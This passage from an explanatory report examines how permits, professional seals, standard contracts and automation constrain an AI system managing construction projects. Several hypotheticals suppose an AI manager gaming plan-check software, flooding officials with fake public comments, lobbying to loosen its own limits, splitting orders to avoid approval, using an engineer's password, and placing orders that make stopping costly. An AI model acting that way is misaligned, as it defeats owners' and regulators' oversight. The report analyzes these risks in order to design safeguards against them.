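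The Regulatory Review objects that the state laws have no expiry date and no procedure for revisiting them as the science changes, and it suggests a ten-year limit. That criticism is stronger against declarations about consciousness than against rules on who may hold a deed, because a legislature can limit property ownership to people and companies without taking a view on whether a machine has feelings.

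Rules about ownership also do little about an AI that controls a site without owning it. The bill addresses this best in section 1357.07, which requires an AI's owner to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" where the system could affect property or public safety. A company that approved every change order without reading it might be negligent under that section, but the bill leaves courts to decide what counts as proper. Missouri's bill would accept compliance with a federal risk management framework as proof of proper oversight. Neither bill expressly requires a project company to keep a person who can overrule the AI or rewrite the operating agreement.

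## Permits: AI-prepared applications and the humans who sign them

A project company that has promised to follow its AI's decisions still needs approval from people outside the company before it can build. For a large data center or factory in the United States, this means people at a planning department, a building department, an electricity utility and sometimes a federal agency. An AI can prepare much of the paperwork, but it can't grant the approval, and a licensed person must sign some of the documents.

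### Six approvals for one building

Each approval involves up to four jobs. Someone prepares the application, someone certifies that it is accurate or that the design is safe, an authority decides, and anyone with standing to object may appeal. The table shows the usual American arrangement, which varies by state and city.

| Approval | Who prepares the file | Who certifies it | Who decides | Where an appeal goes |
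|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | The owner's planners and lawyers | The owner, with a licensed surveyor for the boundaries | Planning staff if the zone allows the use, otherwise a planning board or city council after a hearing | A board of appeals, then a court |
| Federal environmental review, where it applies | The federal agency, or the applicant's consultants under its supervision | The agency, which answers for the content | The agency | A federal court |
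| Building permit | Architects and engineers | The same architects and engineers, with their seals | The building department | A board of appeals, then a court |
| Grid connection | The owner's electrical engineers | The owner, often with an engineer's seal on the diagrams | The utility or grid operator | A state or federal energy regulator |
| Inspections | Contractors and testing laboratories | Laboratories and special inspectors, for example on concrete strength | A city inspector | The head of the building department, then a board of appeals |
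| Permission to occupy | The construction manager, who collects the test and inspection records | Designers and contractors, in some places | The building department | A board of appeals, then a court |

Neighbors can often use the appeals too, so an owner may win a permit and then lose it in court.

Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency must act, for example by letting a project use federal land. It has three levels: a categorical exclusion for types of action that don't normally do significant harm, an environmental assessment for uncertain or minor cases, and an environmental impact statement for actions likely to have significant effects. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91% of energy-related federal actions get a categorical exclusion. That figure is a poor guide for a large project, because the same analysis found that agencies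 review large solar projects more closely than small ones.

An owner can pursue several of these approvals at once, and the slowest one sets the opening date. If the utility needs three years to supply power, a building permit that arrives two months early makes little difference.

### AI plan checks for houses

Cities have tried AI in permitting mostly on small homes. After the fires of January 2025, California gave the city and county of Los Angeles free software to check plans for rebuilt houses, according to *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, a press release from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The software comes from Archistar, a Sydney company.

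LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) sets out the procedure. A homeowner looks up the address, uploads the architectural drawings and answers a few questions. The software finds the rooms, heights and outlines in the drawings and compares them with the rules clause by clause. For a like-for-like replacement, for example, it checks whether the new footprint is more than 10% larger than the old one. The homeowner fixes any failures, uploads the plans again and attaches the final report to the permit application, which a county planner still reviews.

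As of March 2026, the software could not check the hardest parts of a data center's design: structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans.

Archistar says its software cuts a 12-month process to one or two months, but the county's presentations give no measurements to support this. Pasadena Now's *Altadena Rebuild Sees Surge in Permits, But Review Bottlenecks Persist* (2025) reports that by October 2025 officials had issued more than 470 permits in the Eaton Fire area and returned more than 300 plan sets with comments. Those totals don't separate the homeowners who used the software from those who didn't.

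Faster permits have not yet produced many houses. *The Permit Is Not the Porch*, an opinion column (Navarro, 2026), reports that Los Angeles had issued more than 2,600 residential permits in the two main fire areas by January 2026, but owners had completed only 13 homes by early March. Some of that gap is the time it takes to build a house. Navarro suspects that insurance money, construction costs, a shortage of crews and slow utility reconnections also contribute.

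Seattle tested a similar product, CivCheck, between March and October 2025. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* gives unusually full results, including the failures. CivCheck uses AI to turn the drawings into structured data, then applies fixed rules to the data. The city ran two trials, both limited to townhouses, single-family homes and other small dwellings.

In the first trial, the vendor's staff ran 29 old applications through 34 checks for missing or incomplete documents. City staff had originally given 90 reasons for rejecting those applications. CivCheck found 48 of them and missed 7, and its checks did not cover the other 35. The city correctly reports that CivCheck found 87% of the errors it was set up to find, but this was 53% of all the errors that staff had found.

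CivCheck also required a land survey in four cases where staff had waived it. One of those projects was on a steep site, which normally needs a survey, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement. A human reviewer consulted the geotechnical team and dropped the requirement.

The second trial compared CivCheck with city reviewers on 1,262 checks of whether designs complied with the code. They agreed on 92%. In 6.4% of the checks, or about 80, CivCheck passed something that a reviewer then sent back for correction.

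Seattle had to estimate the time savings because no applicant used CivCheck before filing. Assuming that applicants would have fixed every error it found, the median time to get through intake, the first check for completeness, would fall from 54.5 days to 29. Plan review, the detailed check against the code, would fall only from 161 days to 146. Several teams review each design in parallel, so speeding up one of them doesn't help unless it is the slowest. The city recommended a further pilot for intake only, and Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that the city was still looking for funding in June.

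Honolulu opened CivCheck to the public on December 8, 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the average time to a permit decision was 32.5 days for projects that used it and 73 days for projects that didn't, according to Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*. The comparison covers only 19 permits and 17 others, and the numbers come from CivCheck's owner. Applicants who tried the tool early may also have been better organized than the rest. CivCheck probably does save time, since corrections per project fell from 23.5 to 7.7, but how much is uncertain. Since September 1, 2026, eligible residential applicants have had to use CivCheck, which should give Honolulu a larger and less selective sample.

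Other figures measure staff effort. Employees in Bellevue, near Seattle, estimated that AI tools for answering pre-application questions saved them 152 hours in one month (City of Bellevue, 2026). Applicants may not notice a difference if the city spends those hours on other work.

### AI drafts for reactors and environmental reviews

For larger projects, the most detailed evidence comes from nuclear power, where the safety documents alone run to thousands of pages. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted one chapter of a safety document for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who read the draft estimated that the tool would halve the time needed to write the document.

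The analysts also found serious mistakes. The draft included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. It gave the thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host at most 20. It also still contained parts of the AI agents' conversation with each other. GPT-4o was already old by then, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the draft looked enough like a safety document that it took specialists to find the mistakes.

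In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a second test, in which a tool from the startup Everstar produced 208 pages of a license application in a day. The same work takes a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert reviewer called the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. Nobody has built or licensed the reactor described in the application, so the test didn't include a regulator's decision.

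Six weeks is less than 2% of the seven years that NuScale, a small-reactor company, spent on licensing, which cost $500 million. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) gives those totals and analyzes more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications. It finds that exchanges of information, such as written questions and audits from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), dominate the dealings between applicants and the regulator. AI could therefore save more time by helping both sides with the questions than by drafting chapters faster. A presidential order now requires the NRC to finish licensing within 18 months.

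NRC staff also use AI. A tool called SimplifAI helps them review requests to raise a reactor's power, which *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment". An NRC official has said that AI is shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

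In environmental review, the authority often writes the main document itself. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs PermitAI, a set of tools for federal agencies, and worked with OpenAI to test whether coding agents could draft parts of environmental impact statements. Nineteen experts prepared 102 test cases from published statements. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) calls the results promising and says the systems still need human oversight. Despite its title, it gives no figure for time saved.

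### The professional seal

American states generally reserve engineering and architecture for licensed people, with exceptions that often include small houses. An engineer certifies a drawing by stamping it with a seal that shows their name and license number. The seal means that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which requires personally directing it, not just paying for it or managing the firm.

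California's rules for engineers include a test of responsible charge. The engineer who signs must be able to answer an equally qualified engineer's questions about the design decisions in enough detail to show that he or she made them. The test also works for AI drafts. A junior colleague or an AI can calculate the depth of a beam, but the engineer who signs must be able to explain why it is 90 centimeters deep, beyond saying that the software chose that depth.

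AI makes it easier to produce documents that nobody involved could defend. The team that generated the reactor chapter in Idaho was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. That was harmless in a test where specialists read the result, but a construction manager under pressure might be tempted to send such a draft straight to an engineer to seal.

A harder problem is that an AI manager can issue drawings faster than an engineer can review them. Suppose the owner of a data center switches to heavier generators, and the AI manager reissues 600 structural drawings in a week. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need 100 hours to read them all. The engineer can delay the project, bring in colleagues or sign drawings unread. Signing them unread costs the least, unless an error the engineer missed later damages the building.

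A seal on an unread drawing still has some value because it identifies a person who can lose a license and who usually has insurance, but it is poor evidence that the roof will hold the generators. The owner could limit the AI to as many revisions as the engineers can review, or pay a second engineer to recalculate the most heavily loaded beams with different software. Either would sacrifice some of the speed that made the AI attractive, but rebuilding a roof would cause a much longer delay.

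The seal matters more where the authority does less checking. StateScoop reported that Los Angeles set up a pilot in 2025 that allows qualified architects to self-certify during plan check. Self-certification is reasonable for a house the architect designed and knows well, but it would be risky for 600 AI-generated sheets because the architect's signature might be the only human check before construction.

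The NRC has kept responsibility with applicants. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a rule the agency finalized in October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still meet every requirement and identify any differences that could affect safety. An AI system that mixes up two reactor designs could easily get those differences wrong, and the applicant would be responsible for the error.

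### Permits as a check on an AI manager

The great advantage of permits over a project company's internal controls is that the official doesn't work for the owner. The police in Stockholm sent back Mona's sketch of the café seating without needing to know anything about the AI that drew it. Several authorities review a large project in turn, so an inspector may catch an error that the plan reviewer missed.

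Permits control buildings much better than they control the people or AI systems that manage them. A building department checks whether the exits are wide enough and the structure is strong enough. If one AI system manages forty warehouses in forty cities and every design meets the code, each department should approve its own warehouse, and none has a reason to count the others. Overseeing how much one AI system controls would require a different authority, or at least a shared register.

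Permit offices can also receive more applications than they can review promptly. Los Angeles received 1,954 filings in the two fire areas in October 2025, more than five times the level before the fires, according to Navarro. Many AI managers filing at once could cause a similar surge without any disaster. Even in ordinary times, the median building permit takes 280 days in San Francisco and 185 in Seattle, the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026) found. An overloaded office that keeps its standards gets slower, which is unfair to other applicants but does not let unsafe plans through. The surge becomes dangerous if the city responds by removing the human reviewer. Archistar says some cities already allow its software to approve plans with no human technical review.

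Software that screens applications first can protect reviewers from having to read too many careless ones, but it also lets applicants learn by trial and error what will pass. Los Angeles homeowners may revise and upload their plans repeatedly. A homeowner does this a few times, but an AI manager could try thousands of small variations and keep whichever one passed, even if it passed only because the software misread it. CivCheck's 6.4% rate of wrong passes came from people who were not trying to fool it. Cities could limit uploads and should keep a human review after the screening.

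Applicants and authorities may also rely on the same AI models. The Idaho team drafted its chapter with an OpenAI model, and in January 2026 the NRC listed ChatGPT Enterprise, another OpenAI product, among the tools it was testing. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to add search functions to PermitAI that help companies prepare federal applications. A model that wrongly treats boric acid as necessary for every reactor may write the mistake into an application and then miss it in review. There is no public evidence that this has happened. CivCheck's fixed rules reduce the risk for simple requirements such as a minimum room size, but catching errors like those in the reactor draft requires an expert who knows the design.

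### Applying for permission and influencing the permit office

An AI manager has to deal with officials to get a permit, so a rule against influencing people could stop it from doing its job if the rule covered every contact. To apply, it gives the authority information about one project, then accepts the decision or appeals it. CalMatters' *How do you get a housing permit in California?* (2026) describes paid consultants whose whole job is guiding applicants through California's housing bureaucracy. An AI doing the same work would have no more power than these consultants, at least on a single project.

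Gaining influence means changing the official's incentives or the rules themselves, for instance through campaign donations, job offers or lobbying. The effect outlasts the application and can help later projects too. Permit rules are open to change. *The Senate’s Big Bipartisan Permitting Deal, Explained* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that senators agreed in September 2026 on a bill that would remove longstanding obstacles to building power lines and other energy infrastructure. Data center owners have good reasons to want such a law, and many lobby openly. An AI manager that joined this lobbying would be helping to loosen one of the main outside limits on its own work.

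An AI manager may properly submit one public comment in support of its project, but it could also generate 5,000 that seem to come from local residents. PermitAI includes a tool that sorts and summarizes comments. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* objects that comments are more than data to process, because they are one of the few ways residents can have a direct say in federal decisions. The group worries that real comments will lose their force in a summary. Fake comments would make that worse, because an official who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice that they sound alike.

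Even an ordinary application can have a small, lasting effect on the software an authority uses to check plans. LA County tells homeowners that by using its plan checker they are "helping train the AI model". The plans for one house will hardly change the software, but an AI manager that submitted thousands of plans might unintentionally change it more.

An owner can enforce most of this distinction by limiting what the AI's accounts can be used for. The AI manager could write to the permit office about specific applications, from an address that identifies it as an AI, while the owner's staff handle donations, hiring and any contact with legislators. The owner could still lobby on the AI's advice, but a person would have to decide to do so, under lobbying laws that already apply to people and companies.

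## Contracts: how standard forms limit a manager who is not the owner

A permit allows the owner to build, but the owner needs contracts to oblige anyone to pour concrete or deliver a transformer. On large projects, lawyers usually start from standard forms published by professional bodies. These forms are useful evidence about AI managers because their drafters faced a similar problem, a manager who spends someone else's money. The American Institute of Architects' *Standard Form of Agreement Between Owner and Construction Manager as Adviser* (2019) has copyright dates going back to 1973. *Updated AIA contracts clarify the role of construction managers* (Caulfield, 2019) reports a ten-year revision cycle, so the 2019 editions are still current.

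### Adviser or constructor

The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes separate forms for the two roles a construction manager can take. An adviser and the architect together administer the owner's trade contracts, according to AIA Contract Documents' *Summary* of the adviser's agreement. A constructor controls the work through its own subcontracts, according to AIA Contract Documents' *Construction Manager as Constructor (CMc) Family*.

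| | Manager as adviser | Manager as constructor |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the trade contracts | Owner | Manager |
| Who pays if the work costs more than planned | Owner | Manager, above any guaranteed maximum price, unless the owner caused the increase |
| Capital the manager needs | Enough to run an office | Enough to pay trades before the owner pays, and to absorb losses |
| Insurance and bonds | Liability insurance | Liability insurance, cover for the construction work, and often bonds |
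| Whom an unpaid trade contractor sues | Owner | Manager |
| What happens to the trade contracts if the owner dismisses the manager | They continue | The owner has to take them over or replace them |

Suppose a constructor guarantees a maximum price of $300 million and the work costs $312 million. The constructor loses $12 million unless it can show that the owner changed the work. If the manager were an adviser instead, the owner would pay the $312 million and the adviser would still collect its fee. Advisers also carry some risk, and the State of Delaware's *Supplementary Conditions to AIA C132-2019* require them to hold at least two kinds of insurance.

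A company that took the constructor's job and let an AI run it would need a large reserve of money, and the AI would direct that reserve as well as the project. The reserve pays for risk, which the owner can carry instead, and isn't needed to coordinate cranes and deliveries. An owner who wants to limit an AI manager's resources therefore has a good reason to choose the adviser arrangement. The guaranteed price would also put pressure on the company that runs the AI, but might have little direct effect on how the AI behaves.

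The South Carolina Office of State Engineer's *Standard Form of Agreement Between Owner and Construction Manager as Constructor* (2022), an edited version of the AIA form, makes the constructor's role narrower in one respect by forbidding the manager to act in the owner's name without specific written authority. The constructor buys steel on its own credit, while an adviser whom the owner has also authorized to sign purchase orders buys it on the owner's credit. An adviser with a loosely written authority could therefore cost the owner more than a constructor could.

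### The FIDIC Engineer

The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) publishes contracts that are common on international projects. Its *General Conditions* (2017) for owner-designed works describe the manager's powers in unusual detail. The owner (the "Employer") appoints an "Engineer" to instruct the contractor, order changes and certify payments. In this work the Engineer "shall be deemed to act for the Employer." The contractor takes instructions only from the Engineer and the Engineer's named deputies. The Engineer can order changes to the building but can't amend the contract or release either side from its obligations.

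The owner may list decisions that need its consent in the Particular Conditions, the part of the contract that the parties write for their own project. But whenever the Engineer makes such a decision, the owner's consent "shall be deemed to have been given," whether or not the Engineer asked for it. The owner also can't add further limits on its own after signing. In training slides, FIDIC (2023) contrasts this with the Pink Book, an earlier edition for projects financed by development banks, which let the owner do so.

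The Engineer works for the owner but must act neutrally when the owner and contractor disagree over a claim, such as who pays for unexpected rock in the ground. The owner can't make the outcome depend on its own consent. The law firm Fenwick Elliott warns in *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions* that an amendment requiring consent would arguably breach the principles that FIDIC considers essential to its contracts. The Engineer has 42 days to seek an agreement and, if that fails, another 42 to decide. If neither side objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final and binding. The Engineer can therefore oblige the owner to pay the contractor.

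If an AI prepared 60 decisions in one week, the owner would have 28 days to study all of them, and any mistake the owner missed would become final. The owner could ask for a longer period to object when there are many decisions.

Under the form, if the contractor questions a deputy's instruction and the Engineer doesn't reply within seven days, the instruction remains in force. But if the contractor warns that an instruction from the Engineer is unsafe, unlawful or really a change order, the instruction is cancelled unless the Engineer replies within seven days. An owner could extend the second rule to everything an AI drafts, so that a doubtful instruction lapses unless a person confirms it. This would cause some delay whenever the person is busy.

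An AI couldn't hold the post under the standard wording. Even if the owner appoints a firm, the firm must name a "natural person" who is a qualified professional engineer, and the deputies must be natural persons too. The AI could still prepare the instructions that the named engineer issues.

That arrangement also makes the AI easier to remove. To replace the Engineer, the owner must notify the contractor "not less than 42 days before the intended date of replacement," and the contractor has 14 days to object. The owner can't appoint anyone to whom the contractor has reasonably objected. The owner may appoint a temporary replacement at once if the Engineer dies, falls ill, resigns or can't do the work, but not because the owner has lost confidence in the Engineer. An AI appointed as Engineer could therefore keep issuing bad instructions for six weeks before the owner could replace it. If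 the AI only works for a human Engineer, the Engineer can disconnect it the same day, because the form gives the contractor no say over the Engineer's software.

The Engineer would still have to manage without it. If drawings or instructions then arrive unreasonably late, the contractor can claim extra time, its costs and a profit on those costs. FIDIC's later corrections, which took effect in January 2023 (FIDIC, 2022), made only small wording changes to these clauses.

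### What the contractor may assume

Suppose the owner privately tells its Engineer to ask it before approving any expensive change, and the Engineer orders the contractor to move a cable trench for $200,000 without asking. Once the contractor does the work, the owner has to pay even though it never agreed, because the contract presumes its consent. The owner can still complain to the Engineer.

The general law of agency often leads to the same result. If an owner introduces someone to suppliers as its manager, suppliers may usually rely on the authority such a manager would normally have. A limit in an internal email doesn't bind a supplier who has never seen it.

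This is hard on the owner but probably fair, because the owner chose the manager and a contractor with 200 workers on site can't stop at every instruction to investigate the owner's internal approvals. The owner's remedy is to claim compensation from the manager, which works reasonably well when the manager is an insured engineering firm. If the manager is an AI system, the only party to claim against may be a software vendor whose contract caps its liability at one year's subscription fees.

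An owner who uses an AI manager therefore needs to stop unauthorized instructions before they reach the contractor. FIDIC's communication rules help by requiring a valid instruction to be on signed paper or come through an agreed electronic system, from an address "uniquely assigned" to an authorized representative. The owner can let the AI draft instructions and give only the named engineer the means to send them. This safeguard fails if the AI has the engineer's password, because the AI could then send an instruction that looks valid to the contractor.

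### Buying switchgear for a data center

Suppose the owner of a data center expects to pay $6 million for switchgear. The AI manager acts as adviser, and the owner will sign the order.

The electrical engineer writes the specification, and the manager comments on cost, delivery and how the equipment will fit with other contractors' work. Under AIA's agreement for advisers, the manager also helps prepare the bidding documents. If those documents require cabinets no wider than 80 centimeters and delivery within 40 weeks, and only one manufacturer can meet both conditions, the manager has chosen the supplier before anyone bids. An AI manager may do this unintentionally, for example by copying the dimensions from a previous project's data sheet. The owner can ask the electrical engineer to justify each requirement that excludes a manufacturer, and can check before issuing the documents that at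 least three manufacturers can comply.

Manufacturers then bid. If the AI receives the bids and sends the owner a shortlist, the owner may never learn about a cheaper offer the AI rejected for a missing form. The owner can easily avoid this by having bids arrive in an account its own staff control and by reading the reasons for each rejection.

At the award stage, the owner should sign one contract for $6 million. An AI with authority to place small orders could instead buy the cabinets, breakers, control panels and cables separately, each below the amount that needs approval. Splitting an order is sometimes sensible, since several suppliers may deliver sooner than one, but it also replaces one decision reserved for the owner with dozens that the AI can make alone. A limit on each order won't prevent this, so the owner needs to add up the orders for each work package and each supplier.

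After the award, the company that will use the servers asks for more power, so the switchgear needs extra breakers. On AIA's forms for the adviser arrangement, a change order needs the owner's signature as well as those of the manager, architect and contractor. Under FIDIC, the Engineer can order the change. Twelve changes of $90,000 each would add $1.08 million, or 18% of the original price, although no single one looks alarming. A supplier who expects easy approvals might bid low and plan to recover the money through changes.

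FIDIC has a useful model for this, although it protects the contractor. If one change costs more than 10% of the original contract amount, or all changes together exceed 30%, the contractor can demand evidence that the owner can pay. An owner could write a similar rule to protect itself, requiring its staff to review the whole contract once the changes reach a set total.

The manufacturer tests the switchgear at the factory, and the contractor's crew tests it again on site. AIA's agreement for advisers requires the manager to coordinate and observe the site tests. An AI can compare thousands of readings with the specification, but somebody has to confirm that the readings came from this equipment, so the owner should send an engineer. FIDIC's form also gives the owner some protection against a careless approval, because the Engineer's acceptance or inspection doesn't relieve the contractor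 of responsibility for defects.

### Payment checks and bonds

The owner should hold back part of the payment when the switchgear arrives. Construction contracts commonly allow this, often for 5% or 10% of each payment, until the work is finished and the defects are fixed. Ten percent of this order is $600,000, which gives the manufacturer a reason to return if a breaker fails. A manufacturer with plenty of other orders may refuse to wait for the money, but a bank guarantee for the same amount can serve the same purpose. Holding back money is less useful if the AI ordered the wrong equipment and the manufacturer delivered it as ordered.

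The owner can also separate approval from payment. On AIA's forms, the manager and architect both sign the contractor's application for payment, and the owner then pays. The manager's signature is weaker evidence than many owners may assume, because under the standard wording it does not mean that the manager has inspected the work exhaustively or reviewed suppliers' payment requests to the trade contractor. If the architect relies on a progress report that the AI wrote, the architect's signature adds little to the manager's. The lender's inspector is a better check if the inspector visits the site and counts the cabinets.

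Bonds give another outside party a reason to check the contractor. Under a performance bond, an insurer or bank promises to pay, or to arrange completion, if the contractor fails to do the work. A payment bond covers subcontractors and suppliers whom the contractor doesn't pay. Under FIDIC, the owner can keep the contractor off the site until the contractor provides its performance security. The issuer normally examines the contractor's finances and past work before agreeing to a bond. If an AI has steered an order toward a weak company, the issuer may refuse the bond or charge a high price for it, either of which would warn the owner. But a bond on the contractor won't cover the manager's own mistakes.

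### Orders placed by software

An owner can't get out of an order on the ground that no person saw it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. West Virginia's version of the relevant clause, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, provides that software on both sides can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions." The act's drafters regarded such software as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw in the 1990s that software might one day act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent."

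The act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave no chance to correct it, but it has no matching protection for a company whose own software makes the mistake. The company must rely on its contract or on the general law of mistake, which tends to be hard to invoke unless the other side had reason to notice the mistake.

In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, approved a model law for automated contracts, which is binding only in countries that enact it. Its rules, published with a guide (UNCITRAL 2025), lead to similar results but are more detailed. A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. An automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system,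 who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide leaves the law of agency in place, so if a management firm runs the AI for an owner, the firm's authority to act for the owner still matters.

An optional article would help some owners by preventing the other side from relying on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the data center has room for four rows of switchgear and the AI orders forty. A manufacturer that has studied the floor plan should realize something is wrong. If the AI orders five, the manufacturer may assume the owner wants a spare. The article is therefore more likely to protect owners from absurd orders than from plausible mistakes, which are probably more common.

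The model law also lets the parties agree on their own procedure for deciding whose action an automated message is. An owner could make a private limit effective by agreeing with each supplier that an order above a certain size counts only after a named person confirms it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for automated contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute had not approved their May draft. Such clauses would also reduce disputes. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the arbitration body AAA-ICDR, raises the question of what will happen when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority.

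Construction software already places some orders. *How AI Agents are Transforming Construction* (Tell, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), on Procore's website, describes agents that predict which materials a site needs, automate orders and track deliveries. Other agents look for irregularities in subcontractors' payment claims and give "initial approvals within set delegated authorities." The word "initial" suggests that a person approves the payment later. The article names no customer or amount, so it is evidence that vendors offer limited purchasing authority, but not of how much money any large project lets an agent commit without approval. Luna and Mona are better-documented examples of AI systems buying things unaided, although they bought shelves and groceries.

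### Suspension and termination

Disconnecting an AI manager stops new orders but doesn't cancel those already placed. To stop the project, the owner has to suspend or end the contracts. Suspension pauses the work and leaves the contracts in force. Termination for convenience lets the owner end a contract without proving that the other side did anything wrong, but the owner has to pay to do so.

Usually only the owner may terminate for convenience, but contracts often let the manager suspend work too, for instance when an excavation looks unstable. An AI manager could reasonably have that power if only a person could order work to resume, since a needless pause costs money but a collapse can kill people. But if a company's operating agreement binds it to follow its AI, the AI in effect decides whether the company uses any of these rights.

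Dismissing an adviser is fairly simple because the owner holds the trade contracts. AIA's agreement leaves a blank for a termination fee, and the owner also pays the manager's costs of ending its consultants' agreements. The fee can also fall due if the manager chooses to leave after a long suspension. The practical difficulty is keeping access to project information, because AIA's agreement makes the manager responsible for running the central document system. An owner should therefore have administrator access and a current copy of the records before dismissing an AI manager.

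Ending the trade contracts costs much more. Suppose the electrical contractor has completed $15 million of a $40 million contract and expected a 6% profit on the rest, or $1.5 million. FIDIC's form generally bars claims for lost profit but allows them when the owner terminates for convenience, so the owner could owe that $1.5 million in addition to payment for the finished work. The contractor also has to send crews home and remove equipment. The owner may keep using the contractor's own drawings only if it has paid for them.

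The cost of canceling the switchgear order can rise quickly. Suppose the manufacturer charges 20% of the order price for cancellation before it buys parts, 60% once assembly begins, and the full price after the factory test. Canceling the $6 million order would cost $1.2 million in the third month and $6 million in the tenth. By the tenth month, the owner would also have cabinets built for a building it no longer wants, and another buyer might not be able to use them.

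These costs can make it rational to finish a project that the owner would not start today. Suppose finishing will cost another $100 million, stopping will cost $30 million, and the half-built site would sell for nothing. Finishing costs only $70 million more than stopping, so the owner should continue if the completed building will be worth more than $70 million. Money already spent doesn't affect this decision. Early in the project, when finishing would cost $280 million and stopping $5 million, the building would have to be worth more than $275 million. The owner has the same legal right to stop at both points but is much less likely to use it at the later one.

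An AI manager can make a project more expensive to stop just by being efficient. Manufacturers' queues are long, so a good manager orders early, and each early order adds a cancellation charge. An AI with the goal of keeping the project going could place the same orders, and the owner couldn't tell the difference from the orders alone.

The owner can at least keep track of what it would cost to stop, by requiring every bidder to state its cancellation charges and having someone other than the AI report that cost each month. It can also order equipment in batches, or negotiate the right to transfer an order to another buyer. That right has to be in the contract from the start, because FIDIC's form doesn't allow either side to transfer the contract without the other's agreement. Batches may cost more and arrive later, so an owner who is certain to finish the building would gain little from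 them.

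## Machines: automated dam construction in Japan and China

An owner who terminates a contract can order the contractor to leave, but a driverless bulldozer keeps working until somebody stops it. Driverless machines would also let an AI manager do more. Luna had to find painters to paint a wall, whereas an AI connected to automatic trucks and rollers could move thousands of tonnes of gravel without asking anyone.

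Some of the best evidence on such machines comes from dams. Dam sites are good places to try new technology because builders repeat the same tasks many times in very large work yards, according to *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT).

### The Naruse Dam

The Naruse Dam, in the snowy north of Japan, is designed to be 114.5 meters high, with a crest 755 meters long. The Japanese state is the client, and the contractor is a joint venture of Kajima and two other construction companies, according to *成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), a site-visit report by the Japan Construction Machinery and Construction Association (JCMA). Most of the dam is cemented sand and gravel, which machines spread and compact in layers.

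Kajima's automation system, A4CSEL (read "quad accel"), runs three types of machine there without drivers. Dump trucks carry the mix across the dam, bulldozers spread it and vibrating rollers compact it. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, describes them as ordinary machines to which Kajima has added satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer. Under ordinary remote control each machine needs its own operator, but Kajima (2023) describes one A4CSEL operator giving instructions to many machines.

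In *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション*, Kajima engineers Izushi and Hamamoto (2024) explain how people and software divide the decisions. Staff enter the work area, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. Software adapted from factory scheduling then generates the timetable. It uses a genetic algorithm, which produces many possible orders of work, scores them on criteria such as time, cost and safety, and recombines the better ones. Scheduling about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks over 12 hours took around ten minutes.

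The system simulates the plan to check that it will work. A control program then sends each machine its next task and compares progress with the timetable. The machines make small corrections themselves, for example when a truck has tipped its load slightly off target. People still supervise the whole process. In a newsletter from the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, Hisashi Aoki, who worked on planning and control at the dam, compared his job to a conductor's.

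Since 2023 the supervisors have been able to work away from the dam. Three operators in Odawara, more than 400 kilometers away, worked in shifts to run 14 machines day and night. Kajima needed as many operators as it would have on site, but they didn't have to be posted to the mountains. The operators also steered excavators by remote control to shape the edges of the dam, because that work is too irregular for the automatic system.

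In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic meters of material, a Japanese monthly record and almost 6% of the dam's volume. Automation doesn't fully explain the record, because a mixing plant and conveyor belts had to supply the material fast enough.

The same caution applies to the labor figures. According to Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an application for an industry prize, one controller ran up to seven automatic trucks over a total of three and a half months, doing work that would otherwise take 11 people. But in the 11-person method, the trucks drive all the way to the mixing plant. At Naruse, conveyors carry the material about 800 meters from the plant to the dam, so some of the saving comes from the conveyors. A clearer benefit of automation is that the trucks can reverse for up to 600 meters, which is very difficult for human drivers and saves turning around.

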